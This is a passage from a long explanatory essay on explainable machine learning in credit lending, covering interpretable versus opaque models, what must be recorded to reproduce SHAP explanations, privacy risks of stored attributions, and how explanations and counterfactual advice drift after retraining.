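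An average over 24 datasets can also hide a large loss on one of them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. But on three medical datasets with between 155 and 768 patients, one of Krishnamoorthy's compact models beat every other type by 0.005 to 0.01 in AUC. With so few patients, a flexible model can easily learn chance patterns in the sample.

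*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of XGBoost on average when predicting quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes. A large opaque model chose the boosting machine's four interaction terms. This is a good use for an opaque model, since the applicant's score still comes from terms that people can inspect.

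A lender that wants an interpretable model to predict default needs to try several methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best when the outcome was a quantity. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, no method consistently did best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which one would.

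Opaque models have also improved. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods with the Elo system from chess, which turns wins and losses into points. In June 2025, a neural network called RealMLP scored 1,569 and XGBoost scored 1,446, each after tuning and combining several versions of the model. Under the Elo formula, this 123-point gap means RealMLP should beat XGBoost on about 67% of datasets.

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, now lead the same benchmark. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), one of its models ranked fourth out of 109 entries in November 2026, 94 points behind the leader. Progress has been fast. TabPFN-v2, a foundation model that came first on 11 datasets in the 2025 results, had an average rank of about 50 among 99 methods in the classification results in *TabAbax* (2026). A model that matches XGBoost therefore no longer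 necessarily matches the best opaque model. But Elo counts narrow and wide wins equally, so a lender still has to measure the performance gap on its own loans.

In the lending experiment by Amed and colleagues, XGBoost far outperformed logistic regression on small-business loans. The result shows that the lender needs a more flexible model than logistic regression, but that model could still be interpretable. Standard logistic regression fits a straight line for each feature, and the team didn't test an additive model, which can fit curves.

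Rudin offers a conjecture about why interpretable models are often about as accurate as more complex ones. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, a collection known as the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Very different algorithms often achieve similar accuracy on the same dataset, which suggests that these sets are often large. The conjecture doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular problem or that an algorithm can find it.

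### Images and text

Rudin and Carlson (2019) make the stronger claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even among deep neural networks. They agree that deep learning leads in computer vision but say it does not lead for most other problems.

For images, the evidence comes mainly from prototype networks, which Rudin reports are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. But prototype networks are only partly readable, and concept bottleneck models can lose a lot of accuracy when their list of concepts is incomplete. The claim therefore holds for images only if "interpretable" includes partly readable models.

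Post hoc explanations also do worse on images and text, so they don't make up for the lack of an accurate interpretable model. Bilodeau and colleagues found that all the methods they tested were close to guessing on images, and Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement between methods on text than on tables. A hospital that can't find an accurate interpretable model for X-rays would do better to test an opaque one thoroughly, including on images from other machines, than to trust its heatmaps.

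### Whether people can use readable models

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that researchers often call a type of model interpretable because "you'll know it when you see it". They call for tests with real users and real tasks, which benchmarks rarely include. Billa and colleagues, for instance, compare accuracy and use measures such as tree size as stand-ins for readability.

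Experiments with people give interpretable models less support than one might expect. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Working out what a scorecard will predict is a different task from noticing that the prediction is wrong. A loan officer who has added up the points correctly may feel reassured and overlook something unusual in the file.

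Users of post hoc explanations have similar trouble. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists didn't understand current interpretability tools well and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. Neither an interpretable model nor a post hoc explanation can replace a test of whether it helps the intended reader make better decisions.

Readable models can also mislead, because a curve that shows clearly and accurately how the model behaves may tempt people to take its pattern for a fact about the world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) observes that additive models with similar accuracy can produce noticeably different curves. A lender that sees a sharp rise in risk at age 30 in one model might build a policy around it, even though an equally accurate model would show a gentle slope. Rudin warns that a feature's importance in a purely predictive model doesn't show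 that the feature causes the outcome.

### The case for explaining an opaque model

Defenders of post hoc explanation can argue that most people who ask for an explanation have a narrow question, and that a partial answer is enough if someone can check it.

Debugging is the clearest example of a task for which a post hoc explanation can be enough. A developer who runs SHAP and finds that a loan model depends on debt-collection calls doesn't need to know how the rest of the model works. The developer can remove that column and retrain the model to see how much it relied on it. Rudin partly concedes this when describing a neural network that was meant to detect pneumonia but had picked up on the word "portable", printed on X-rays from one type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. However, an explanation that reveals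 no fault doesn't prove that the model has none.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one of several checks in an MLOps pipeline and proposes training models so that explainers disagree less about them. That would make the choice of explainer less important, though explainers that agree can still be wrong.

Recourse, or advice on how to reverse a decision, is the other strong case, since a lender can check a counterfactual by running the model. Rudin objects that the best change depends on what is easiest for the applicant, who may find it simpler to save money than to get a better-paid job. The lender doesn't know which is easier, and the applicant may not either until they try. Advice from a scorecard has the same problem, but the scorecard lets applicants see every option and choose. With an opaque model, the lender can offer several counterfactuals,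 but only those its program found.

Some of Rudin's other objections to opaque models can be met without making the model readable. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges may not realise that they need to allow for it themselves. They could learn this from a published list of inputs. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. With only three inputs, as in the CORELS list, the figure would be 3%, even if the model were opaque.

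### Trying the interpretable model first

Rudin suggests two ways to put the argument into law. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

A regulator would struggle to apply the stricter rule without deciding what "equally accurate" means. An AUC of 0.9080 is lower than 0.9094, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The weaker rule avoids this problem by making the gap public and letting people argue over whether it justifies a less readable model. It would also fit easily into an existing pipeline, since the lender already produces a test report for each candidate model.

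Computing time is a poor reason to skip comparing an interpretable model with a black-box one. In Krishnamoorthy's benchmark, tuning an explainable boosting machine took 21 seconds on average, compared with 8 for XGBoost. Choosing meaningful features and checking the model's curves is the greater difficulty, because it requires expertise that Rudin acknowledges many organisations lack.

For loans and similar tabular problems, the evidence is strong enough that a lender should have to show how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model before it chooses an opaque one. If the loss is tiny, it has little excuse for using the opaque model. If careful attempts at an interpretable model still leave a large gap, the third step of the argument fails for that problem. Choosing the interpretable model would then mean refusing more people who would have repaid, or lending to more people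 who won't, and the lender has to weigh that harm against the harm of giving less complete reasons. If it chooses the opaque model, it can use an attribution to compare an applicant with a stated reference group, and a counterfactual that it has run through the model to advise the applicant what to change.

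## What must be recorded to reproduce an explanation

A lender that gives applicants reasons computed with SHAP may have to show, eighteen months later, where those reasons came from. It needs to have saved both the explainer, which it can use on thousands of applications, and the explanation, which is the output for one applicant, such as a list of numbers or the wording of a notice. Packt's *Understanding current MLflow explainability integration* makes the same distinction, and MLflow has a separate function for saving each. The lender needs the explanation to prove what it told the applicant, and the explainer so that someone can check that explanation.

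### What goes wrong without each field

The record has to identify the exact model file, because neither an alias such as "champion" nor instructions for retraining will reliably recover it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained models on the same data with different random seeds and got different explanations. On their two smallest datasets, with 988 and 392 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running language models, recommends recording immutable revisions instead of names. A lender can record a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also linking the approved version to the live deployment and its configuration. A loan record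 should therefore include the refusal threshold, because changing it could turn an approval into a refusal at the same score.

The record must contain the applicant's figures as the model received them. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and a credit agency later deletes a missed payment that a bank had reported by mistake. Running the old model on the corrected file might produce an approval, which would help put the mistake right but wouldn't explain the refusal.

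Besides the raw figures, the lender also needs to save the preprocessing code and its constants, because an income of $40,000 could enter the model as −1 one year and −1.5 the next. The lender should also record whether the explainer worked on the original features or the prepared ones. Many pipelines turn a feature such as housing status into separate yes-or-no columns for renting, owning and living with family. If an analyst explains those columns one by one, housing gets three small contributions and may drop out of the main reasons. KernelSHAP may also test an impossible applicant who both rents and owns. Hwang and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the preprocessing and the model as one function and explaining the original features.

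The name of a method isn't enough to identify the explainer, because implementations have different defaults. The R package kernelshap uses 200 background rows by default, whereas MLflow's function uses at most 100. Results can also change between versions. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47.1 corrected wrong values for some tree models when data were missing, and version 0.52.0 corrected the handling of missing values in XGBoost models on graphics processors. To reproduce an explanation that an old bug distorted, an analyst needs the version that contained the bug. Comparing that explanation with one from the corrected version would show whether the applicant received the wrong reasons. SHAP dropped support for Python 3.9 and 3.10 in version 0.50.0, so the two versions may not run in the same environment. The lender should therefore keep the explainer in a Docker image,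 as it does the model.

Without the background data, an analyst can't tell which comparison the numbers describe. In the two-feature example, changing the reference person removed one of the two reasons for the flag. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a starker example, a model that adds four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, to get 10. Compared with a row of zeros, their contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Compared with 100 random rows, whose average output is about 20.36, all four contributions are negative. The lender has to keep the rows themselves, not just a label such as "100 rows from the training data", because another 100 rows could give a different answer.

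Randomness can change the reasons given for a decision even when the model and application stay the same. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whose refusal was attributed in one run mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They chose this case as an illustration, but the top feature also changed often on a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, where it differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for a neural network. On the two small datasets, the usual top feature kept its place about 96–97% of the time. Each run drew 100 new background rows, so saving and reusing those rows would have removed part of this variation.

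The rest of the variation between runs comes from how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. KernelSHAP takes all 240 coalitions that include or leave out just one or two features, then draws the other 960 at random. The paper proposes adding coalitions in order of size and stopping when a group is complete. With a budget of 240 in this example, every run would use the same coalitions.

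Recording a seed may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP's seed setting didn't control the sampling of coalitions, and according to RAPIDS's documentation, results from its GPU version of *KernelExplainer* may vary even with a fixed seed. A lender should run its explainer twice with the same seed before relying on that seed. If the results differ, it can also save the sampled coalitions, or use a method that doesn't sample.

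The lender should save the explanation even if it expects to recompute it, so that it can check the new result against the original. The saved explanation should include the base value, which is the model's average score on the background data, because the base value plus the contributions should equal the model's score. When Hwang and colleagues did this sum, they found that some neural-network results from separate runs implied different scores for the same case. The largest gap was about 0.22 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

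The record needs the times of both the decision and the explanation, because an explanation that an analyst computed after a complaint can't show what the lender knew when it sent the notice. It also needs to identify the recipient, because the applicant may have received two reasons in plain words while a loan officer saw every number. If the lender later finds a bug in its explainer, it will also need to know whom to notify.

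### A complete record

This is an invented record for one refused applicant, using a model with six features:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Identifiers** | Explanation E-90417, for decision D-55208 |
| **Model** | personal-loan-default, version 12, file hash 9f2c…e1; refuses applicants above a 30% probability of default |
| **Input** | Missed payments in the past 12 months: 2; debt-to-income ratio: 0.46; credit history: 3 years; income: $40,000; time in job: 2 years; loan amount: $9,000 |
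| **Preprocessing** | Version 7, code hash 41ab…70; constants file hash c83d…05 (includes average income $60,000, standard deviation $20,000) |
| **Explainer** | Interventional TreeSHAP, SHAP 0.46.0, Docker image hash 77e0…b4; results in log-odds; "approximate" option off |
| **Background data** | Set 12-B: 100 approved applicants, file hash d15f…9c |
| **Random seed** | 17 for choosing the background rows; none for the calculation |
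| **Output** | Base value −1.90; missed payments +0.92; debt-to-income ratio +0.61; credit history +0.24; loan amount +0.16; income −0.18; time in job −0.05; total −0.20, or a 45% probability of default |
| **Time** | Decision: 12 February 2025, 10:42:07 UTC; explanation: 10:42:08 UTC |
| **Recipient** | The applicant, by notice template 3, with two reasons: recent missed payments and debt relative to income |

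The lender saves the large shared items (the model, Docker image and background rows) once, and thousands of records can refer to them by hash. It must keep each file for as long as any record depends on it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cautions that a run record doesn't guarantee an identical rerun. But if TreeSHAP is rerun with the same software and trees, any difference should be no more than rounding.

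### Storing explanations or recomputing them

Suppose the lender makes 50,000 decisions a day with a model that has 100 features. If each contribution takes up 4 bytes, the explanations need

50,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 20 MB a day,

or about 7.3 GB a year. Saving the inputs in the same format would double that, and a kilobyte of other details per record would add about 18 GB. The total would still fit on an ordinary memory card.

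Computing the explanations can cost far more. With SHAP's default number of samples and 100 background rows, one KernelSHAP explanation needs about

(2 × 100 + 2,048) × 100 = 224,800 model evaluations,

whereas the decision itself needed one. Explaining all 50,000 decisions would take about 11 billion evaluations a day.

Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases, at roughly 102,000 evaluations each. At the same speed per evaluation, the lender would need about 12 of these processors running all day, or fewer with a faster model. They also recommend running the explainer several times and reporting how much the results vary. With five runs, storing the contributions would still take only 37 GB a year, but the lender would need about 60 processors. The lender couldn't safely limit the repeats to borderline applicants, because explanations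 of confident predictions were sometimes unstable too.

With KernelSHAP, computation is the main constraint. A US lender needs reasons for every refusal notice anyway, and storing them once computed takes almost no extra resources, so it makes more sense to store the explanations for all refusals and recompute on request only for approved applicants. Computing explanations only on request would take just 0.2% of the work if 100 people a day asked, but it would not supply the reasons for every refusal notice.

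TreeSHAP is fast enough for a lender that uses XGBoost to store an explanation for every decision. At the 0.08 seconds per explanation that Lundberg, Erion and Lee reported, a day's 50,000 explanations would take 67 minutes. They timed the path-dependent version. Even if the interventional version took 0.08 seconds for each of 100 background rows, five such machines could keep up.

Even when explanations are stored, the rest of the record is still needed, because an auditor may want to check that the numbers were right. Recomputing a small sample of them every month would be sensible, while the people who built the pipeline are still around to fix whatever is missing from the record.

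### What an interpretable model still needs

A scorecard needs no explainer, background data or seed, so its records are shorter. The lender must still keep the scorecard version used for the decision, the applicant's figures, the preprocessing, and the output, time and recipient.

The lender also needs the definition of each feature, which is easy to overlook because the names look self-explanatory. If "recent missed payments" covered 12 months when the lender refused the applicant and covers 24 months now, an analyst could apply the old points to a count from the wrong period. If the lender ranks its reasons by comparing applicants with an average borrower, it must keep that average too.

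*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* tested how much must be recorded to reproduce a very simple model, a linear regression with one input. The researchers saved the training and test data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted line. They then followed the saved steps in Excel, removing empty rows, standardising the input and refitting the line, and got the same formula. Even in this easy case, the reproduction would have failed without the preprocessing steps. In a second experiment, with a model they couldn't simulate by hand, they also saved the selected features and the counterfactual explanations.

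### The privacy cost of keeping everything

A complete record contains the applicant's finances, and the background data contain those of perhaps 100 other people. The lender might think it could delete the inputs and safely keep the contributions. In a linear model, however, anyone who knows the coefficient and the average can work backwards. If the debt-to-income ratio contributed 8 risk points, the coefficient is 40 and the average ratio is 0.3, the applicant's ratio was

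0.3 + 8 / 40 = 0.5.

Explanations of more complicated models can also reveal private inputs. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested attacks on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits made-up or previously collected cases, learns how inputs relate to Shapley values, and uses that relationship to infer the inputs behind someone else's explanation report. With 100 queries and a set of similar data, the attacker could reconstruct the private inputs with an average deviation of 10%. Without similar data, the attacker could recover at least 30% of the features, with an average deviation of 14%.

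Attacks that use explanations can harm people whose records were not in the training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and describe explanation reports as sensitive data in their own right. Limiting the number of queries to a service doesn't protect a report that someone has already stolen, and training methods that hide individual training records don't protect a new applicant's inputs. In one study they review, attackers could infer sensitive attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model didn't use those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

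Only four of the 25 studies tried to reconstruct inputs or hidden attributes, and the attack by Luo and colleagues requires access to the model. A lender that doesn't offer explanations through a public service would be harder to attack from outside. But an employee might have both the model and the stored reports, so the lender should protect the contributions as carefully as the applications.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with reproducibility. Data-protection laws such as the EU's can require an organisation to delete personal data when it no longer needs the data or receives a valid request. Luo and colleagues argue that a right to be forgotten should cover explanations too. If the lender deletes a refused applicant's inputs and the feature contributions, it can no longer reproduce that explanation. This may be acceptable once the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

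Deleting a person from the background data affects everybody whose explanation used them. Suppose debt contributed 0.40 on average across 100 comparisons, and 0.90 in the comparison with the person who has asked for deletion. The average of the other 99 is

(100 × 0.40 − 0.90) / 99 ≈ 0.395.

The change is small, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied reasons, and the file would no longer match its hash. A larger background set would reduce the effect of each deletion. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger sets gave more stable explanations, and suggested considering the whole training set. That study used one dataset and one model, and following its suggestion would mean keeping many more people's records for the explainer.

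A lender could instead condense its borrower records into artificial typical cases, as the K-means option in SHAP does. Fewer deletion requests would then affect the background data, although a typical case could still closely resemble a real person. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that explanations based on K-means often had different top-three features from those based on the full training data, though they varied little between runs. A lender that chooses this option should use it from the start, since switching after a deletion request would change explanations it has already sent.

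### A lasting record of one model

A separate record for each explanation helps with the questions people have already asked. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting record of the model's behaviour, from which people can derive different explanations later. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science, in which a good theory must agree with everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe.

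The "theory" has five parts: a store of the opaque model's inputs and outputs, a chosen type of readable model, procedures for building and updating it, the readable model itself, and documentation. The readable model must match the opaque model's output on every stored case. If a new case doesn't fit, the update procedure must restore the match. Separate programs, called interfaces, produce answers from these parts, so an applicant and an auditor can use the same record to answer different questions.

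Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm, CoBoT, on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. CoBoT uses LIME to pick up to three important features for each case, then groups cases into boxes. If the cases were loan applications, one box might cover refused applicants with a debt-to-income ratio between 0.4 and 0.6 and two to four missed payments. CoBoT could stretch the box to include a new refusal just outside it, provided that no approved applicant with the same important features ended up inside. If two cases had identical values for their selected features but different outcomes, CoBoT would allow a fourth feature and rebuild all the boxes from the stored cases. After 4,177 abalone, 187 of which triggered updates, it needed only 20 boxes.

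This summary is compact, but the perfect match applies only to cases already in the store. A new applicant may not fit any box until the update procedure makes room for them. Even a perfect match on outputs doesn't show that the readable model has the right reasons, as Rudin argues about copied predictions. Müller and colleagues accept this and don't claim to reveal the network's true reasoning. Adding the LIME results constrains the boxes further, but those results depend on random variation and LIME's settings.

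The proposal also doesn't replace the individual records. The boxes change as cases arrive, so the same question about the same applicant could get a different answer next month. Each explanation's record would therefore need to include the version of the theory that produced it. Rebuilding the boxes requires the old cases, so deletion requests are a problem here too. Müller and colleagues leave questions about privacy and access to whoever runs the system.

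They also assume that the model stays fixed, and suggest starting a new theory when it changes, perhaps reusing the old inputs. A lender that retrained every month would have to run those inputs through each new model and rebuild the boxes. The approach therefore seems better suited to a model that stays in service for years and is audited repeatedly than to the frequently replaced models in the Lending Club experiment.

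## How explanations change after a model is deployed

If a lender keeps the old model, inputs and explainer, its explanation of a past refusal should never change. But the reasons it gives for new decisions can change if the same model receives different data, the lender retrains the model, or somebody changes the explainer.

These causes can look identical. In the earlier linear model, the debt-to-income ratio had a coefficient of 40 and an average of 0.3, so an applicant with a ratio of 0.5 got 8 risk points. Three different changes would each reduce that to 6:

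| What changed | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × (0.5 − 0.3) | 8 |
| **Data:** the applicant's ratio falls to 0.45 | 40 × (0.45 − 0.3) | 6 |
| **Model:** retraining lowers the coefficient to 30 | 30 × (0.5 − 0.3) | 6 |
| **Explainer:** new background data have an average ratio of 0.35 | 40 × (0.5 − 0.35) | 6 |

Monthly retraining can bring all three changes at once, since the lender may draw new background data from the new training set. The contribution would then be 30 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 3. A developer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Putting the new ratio through the old model and explainer gives 6, then switching to the new model gives 4.5, and then switching to the new background data gives 3. A different order would divide the drop differently, so the team should use the same order every time.

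When explanations change, the explainer is the easiest cause to rule out because the lender can hold it constant. Different explainers can give different explanations of the same model, so a switch from LIME to SHAP could look like a change in the model. Before any switch or upgrade, it is worth running the old and new explainers on the same model and applications and saving both sets of results.

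### New data through the same model

A global explanation averages over many applicants, so it can change when the applicants do, even if the model stays the same. *CredWise* reports little change between 2017 and 2018. The two years' rankings of features by SHAP importance had a correlation of 0.9959, and the top five features were the same.

The inputs had drifted in the meantime. *CredWise* measures this with the population stability index, which divides a feature into bands and adds up

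(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

for each band. If there were only two bands, and the share of applicants in the upper one rose from 20% to 40%, the index would be about 0.20. For the proportion of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, it reached 0.33 in 2018. However, the index compares 2018 with the training period, while the SHAP correlation compares 2018 with 2017. The result therefore doesn't show that the ranking had stayed the same since training.

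### Why equally accurate models can give different reasons

Retraining usually replaces a model with another from the same Rashomon set, a set of models with similar accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set.

Two models can even agree on every decision and still give different reasons. The earlier two-feature model flags a loan only if the applicant has both high debt and a short history. Suppose a second model gives three points for high debt and two for a short history, and flags any loan with five points. It makes the same decision about everybody. Now compare an applicant who has both features with the earlier background group, in which 20 of 100 borrowers had high debt and all had long histories. The first model gives debt 0.4 and history 0.6. The second gives

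debt = 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4

history = 2 × (1 − 0) = 2.

The main reason for the flag is the short history in one model and debt in the other. If the second model gave two points for debt and three for history, its main reason would become the short history, but its decisions would stay the same. More data on who repaid can't show which version is right, because all three always make the same decisions.

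*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common this is by training four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then comparing their SHAP values for cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of pairwise comparisons, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the top three features. For 200 people in a census dataset, SHAP attributed XGBoost's income predictions mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and the same predictions from logistic regression to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression and pass the XGBoost model.

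Tree-based models agreed with one another more than with logistic regression (an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.42). Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent, whereas a linear model gives each feature a contribution that ignores the others. That is plausible, but the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the explainers.

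This matters to a lender whose retraining pipeline, like the one Amed and colleagues built, picks the most accurate of several types of model. Switching from one type to another could change the reasons given in many notices even where the decisions stayed the same.

### Retraining the same type of model

Explanations can change even when a model is replaced by another of the same type. Thackshanaramana writes that training variance "explains nothing", because XGBoost models trained on identical data with different random seeds gave identical explanations. But XGBoost uses no randomness under its default settings, so the experiment probably produced the same model each time. In a further test, the correlation between explanations was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons between neural networks, 10.0% of those between tree-based models and 6.7% of those between linear models.

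*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) reports a more informative test for lenders. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. Accuracy hardly varied, with AUC between 0.774 and 0.781. The customer's credit limit was the most important feature in 96 models and the second most important in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

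Lin and Wang also report an overall agreement of 0.9775 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This suggests that the ranking as a whole was stable, but the figure is high partly because some features were almost always near the top or bottom. They ranked features by their total importance across all accounts, so the result doesn't show how often an individual customer's main reasons changed. They advise against relying on a feature in a refusal notice if its rank is unstable.

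Researchers can identify which kind of randomness in training most changes the explanations for a neural network's predictions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.9% whichever source of randomness they varied.

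They then measured the share of most important features that pairs of models making the same prediction had in common. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap, even though it produced the fewest models close to the best accuracy. The number of accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how much their most important features differ. A lender that retrains a network could try reusing the same starting weights, at no extra cost.

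New training data add another source of change. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, give the example of an applicant who raises their income because a notice cited low salary, only to find that the updated model now cares more about credit score. They studied what happens when a team continues training an existing network on slightly different data, and proved under simplifying assumptions that

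change in the network's parameters ≤ √(L × size of data shift / γ) + C.

L measures how sharply the old model responds to small changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. The weight decay γ penalizes large parameters. Quadrupling γ halves the first term, and smaller changes in the parameters tend to produce smaller changes in the explanations. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how stable their explanations are. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it is more useful for choosing settings to test than for predicting how much a particular explanation will change.

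Some change in a model's explanations is desirable. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) retrains credit models every year, compares their SHAP rankings, and distinguishes healthy adaptation to new borrower behaviour from unwanted instability. A lender could tell the two apart by retraining several times on the same month's data with different seeds. If debt ranks between second and fourth in those runs, a move from second to third the following month could be due to the seed alone. A move to tenth would suggest that borrowers, or the data about them, had changed.

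Another way to reduce the instability is to average the predictions of several models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that explanations varied less between such combined models than between single models. Unlike averaging SHAP values over models that had no part in the decision, this method explains the model that made the decision. However, the lender has to store and run every model in the group.

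### Counterfactuals that expire

An applicant may spend months acting on a counterfactual explanation, and the lender may replace its model in that time. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and tells an applicant that a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 would have lowered the risk to 29.9%. The applicant reaches that ratio, but the new model predicts a risk of 30.2% for the same application, and the lender refuses it again. Searching for the smallest change makes this problem more likely because the search stops just past the threshold.

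In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured how often counterfactuals fail when a neural network is retrained. They found counterfactuals for one network, then trained 100 more networks with one case removed from the training data and another 100 with a different random seed. The table shows how often counterfactuals found by a smallest-change search and by the team's own method, Stable Neighbor Search, failed under the new networks.

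| Dataset | Smallest change: one case removed | Smallest change: new seed | Stable search: one case removed | Stable search: new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 0% | 7% |
| FICO home-equity loans | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30% | 78% | 0% | 4% |

These failure rates are high for such small changes to training. The stable search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network's confidence is high and its score changes slowly. The resulting advice lasts longer but requires larger changes from the applicant. On average, the stable counterfactuals were two to seven times as far from the original application.

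Asking an applicant for a bigger change is less reliable. Across the methods tested, the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on any dataset. A neural network can have several boundaries between approval and refusal, so an applicant who moves away from one may approach another. A bigger change does help with a linear model, which has only one boundary.

Black and colleagues tested only neural networks, so the percentages may not apply to XGBoost. They also did not include a new month's loans, which would change the model through new data as well as random variation. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that updates caused by changes in the data can also invalidate counterfactuals, and proved a trade-off between how hard the advice is to follow and how likely it is to fail.

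In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) try to plan for such updates. Their method looks for the application x″ that minimises

max over δ of loss(M_δ(x″), approval) + λ × cost(x, x″),

where x is the original application and M_δ is the model after a possible update δ. The program finds the update that would do most damage to the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats. Someone must decide in advance how large an update to allow for. If the limit is too low, the advice may still fail, and if it is too high, the applicant has to do more than necessary.

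A counterfactual can expire even if the model never changes. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and owes $18,400, a ratio of 0.46, and the lender says that 0.40 would be enough. The applicant pays off $2,400, which would have been exactly right, but meanwhile their income falls to $38,000. The ratio is now

$16,000 / $38,000 ≈ 0.42,

and the same model refuses them again.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that adding a fixed safety margin can't solve this problem in general, because a strong enough trend will eventually exceed any margin. Giving new advice when the applicant returns may not help either, since that advice also takes time to follow. They instead forecast the range of circumstances the applicant is likely to be in on a future date and look for advice that works across that range. Its success depends on the forecast, and a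 lender may find it hard to predict one person's income two years ahead.

As a simpler precaution when retraining, the lender can run all its recent counterfactuals through the new model before promoting it and count how many fail. This takes one prediction per counterfactual. If many fail, the lender could delay the switch, contact the applicants, or promise to honour its advice until a stated date. Honouring the advice might mean making some loans that the new model scores as too risky, but the applicants did what the lender suggested.

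### Amazon's monitor for feature attributions

SageMaker Clarify, a tool on Amazon's cloud platform, can check automatically whether a deployed model's explanations have shifted. It ranks features by their overall SHAP values in the training data, does the same for live data, and compares the two orders. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates this with an invented college-admissions model:

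| Feature | Training attribution | Live attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The comparison uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It lists the features in their live order, divides each feature's *training* attribution by log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. The divisor is 1 for first place, about 1.585 for second and 2 for third. In live data, class rank comes first, then grade average, then SAT score, so the sum is

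0.05 / 1 + 0.50 / 1.585 + 0.70 / 2 ≈ 0.7155.

The same sum for the original order is

0.70 / 1 + 0.50 / 1.585 + 0.05 / 2 ≈ 1.0405.

Dividing the first by the second gives 0.69. A score of 1 would mean the order hadn't changed, and the tool raises an alert below 0.90.

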